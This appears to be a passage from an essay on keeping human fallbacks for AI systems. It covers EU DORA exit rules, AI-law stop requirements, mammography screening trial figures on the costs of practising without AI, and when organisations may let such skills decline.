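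Recent papers on AI fallbacks mostly recommend drills and don't report the results of any. The closest recent equivalent is probably the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, in which 13 doctors went back to working without AI, but that was a planned experiment that everyone knew about in advance. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that a fallback has to work under real operating pressure, when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy. For the insurance office, a realistic drill would mean switching the model off without warning on a busy Monday, leaving it off all week, and checking that the clerks weren't using chatbots on their phones. A drill on a quiet afternoon would show whether the clerks could find the old templates, but not whether they could keep up with the work.

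### What the law requires

Since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union have been legally required to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. This requirement is in Article 28(8) of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA. The strategies must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service and the end of the contract. Shelby notes that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other technology.

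The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2024* (2024) requires a firm to have a documented exit plan for each such contract and to review and test it periodically. The tests must allow for unforeseen and persistent interruptions, so a plan that works only with a year's notice should fail.

These duties mainly cover leaving a supplier, not managing without AI. A bank could apparently satisfy them with a tested plan to move to another company's model. It must keep enough skilled people to oversee the contract, but someone can oversee a fraud-detection contract well without being able to judge whether a payment is suspicious. If the bank built the model itself, it has no supplier to leave, so only DORA's more general continuity rules would apply.

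AI laws add little. Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements, and only three of those provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, an older South Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend it. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services at least require providers to tell users before a service ends. The EU AI Act mentions backup plans only as something high-risk systems "may" include.

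Perez's proposed duty to sustain a minimum service without AI would set the minimum through separate rules for each sector, because a day without water is much worse than a day without mortgage approvals. He would also have the supervising authority keep its own fallback plan, since it might otherwise depend on the system it has to shut down. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them, which might have helped an agency like Denmark's debt collectors if the copies predated the errors.

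Perez examines American continuity rules. DORA comes closer to his proposal because it requires firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business. But the duty he proposes would also apply when no other AI system is available or allowed. He doesn't say how often institutions should prove they can meet it. Without a regular test like the one reactor operators take, many would probably just produce a document to meet it, much as the Phoenix project did.

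### What if practising without AI harms people?

The strongest reason not to have staff practise working without the AI is that the AI may do the work better. If it does, every patient or customer served during practice gets worse service, to prepare for an emergency that may never happen.

One example is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and also helped the readers look for cancer.

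Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come from sending more healthy women for further tests. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that screening in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and reads a tenth of their mammograms without AI to keep its radiologists in practice. At these rates, it would find about 14 fewer cancers a year than if it used AI for everyone, and its radiologists would have about 8 percent more reading to do.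 Some of the women whose cancers were missed would be diagnosed later, perhaps when treatment was harder.

Practice helps only if the programme loses its AI. Suppose that, without it, radiologists who had never practised would find a fifth fewer cancers, 4.0 per 1,000 instead of 5.0. Over a whole year without AI, practice would prevent 100 missed cancers. Practice itself leads to 14 missed cancers a year, so it breaks even if the chance of such a year is 14 percent. For a three-month interruption, practice would prevent only 25 missed cancers, and the chance would have to be 56 percent a year. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the calculation treats all missed cancers as equally harmful. But unless long interruptions are common, practising on patients looks hard to defend.

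### Practising without giving anyone worse care

Radiologists can practise on real mammograms without depriving women of the AI's help if they read first and see its results afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study that used this method. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than two radiologists without AI. But it saves no reading time, so the hospital gives up the 44 percent saving.

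A cheaper option is to have the AI replace only one of the two radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers simulated using it in place of the second reader, reading time fell by 32 percent and cancer detection rose by 17.7 percent. One radiologist would still read every mammogram, so a hospital could keep most of the saving and give its staff daily practice if it hid the AI's result until they had recorded their own. But radiologists may look less carefully when they know the AI will check their work, so the hospital would still need to test how well they read without it.

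The insurance office could do the same with letters. A clerk would write one by hand, and the model would check it for mistakes before it went out. The customer would wait a little longer but would be no more likely to get a wrong answer.

Simulation avoids the risk entirely. A hospital can give radiologists old mammograms whose outcomes it already knows and tell them immediately what they missed. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. But simulated cases may be less varied than real ones, and they can make the work too easy by including too many cancers. A test set might contain one cancer in every two mammograms, while in real screening a radiologist may read 200 before finding one. Doing well on the test therefore doesn't prove that a radiologist would stay attentive through a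 long run of mammograms without cancer.

A third approach limits practice to a small group who take turns. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes standing rotations in which defence and aerospace operators work without algorithmic support. It also proposes assessing readiness by their unaided performance as well as the condition of their equipment. Keeping the group small means fewer people receive worse service. It also ensures that someone can still teach the others, which matters most under skill dependence. But it hardly helps with scale dependence. If the Swedish method cuts reading by 44 percent and a hospital reduces its radiologists to match, the remaining staff would have to read about 80 percent more than they do now to go back, however well a few of them had practised.

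### When should an organisation let a fallback go?

In Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation can be right to let its staff's skills decline. Each simulated organisation had an automated checker of different quality and chose how much to spend on training and practice. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8 percent of errors while the checker worked and 75.0 percent when the checker first failed. The one with the strongest checker caught 99.3 percent while the checker worked but only 21.5 percent when it failed, because staff no longer got routine practice. Over a long period with many checker failures, the organisation with the strongest checker still missed fewer errors overall, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent.

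That is worthwhile if errors do the same harm whenever they happen, but not if they do more harm during a failure, perhaps because they all come at once or because an attacker has disabled the checker. An organisation worried about this could set a minimum share of errors that staff must be able to catch without the checker. A minimum of half raised costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the strongest checker and did not raise them for the others.

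The fallback can also be small, or unnecessary, if people can safely wait. A screening programme could probably postpone appointments for two weeks with little harm, but an emergency department could not postpone its patients for an hour. If both use AI to decide which cases are urgent, the emergency department needs staff on every shift who are practised at making those decisions without it. The screening programme may need only a second supplier and a way to reschedule appointments.

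Some fallbacks were never good enough to be worth keeping. If an AI system catches far more fraud than the rules it replaced, and criminals have since learned to get round those rules, restoring the rules might be worse than suspending the riskiest payments for a few days. An organisation can sometimes rely on skills that other people keep up for their own reasons. If a robotaxi company withdraws its cars, for example, its passengers can turn to ordinary drivers. The insurance office's progress updates need no fallback, because customers managed without them before.

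An organisation that decides to give up a fallback can still keep part of it. The bank may be unable to justify spending 2 million a year on a rules engine that is always ready to run. But writing the rules would take up the first two months of rebuilding one, so the bank could pay one of its former engineers for a few days each month to keep an up-to-date copy of them. That would cut the restoration time from nine months to seven, for perhaps 50,000 a year.
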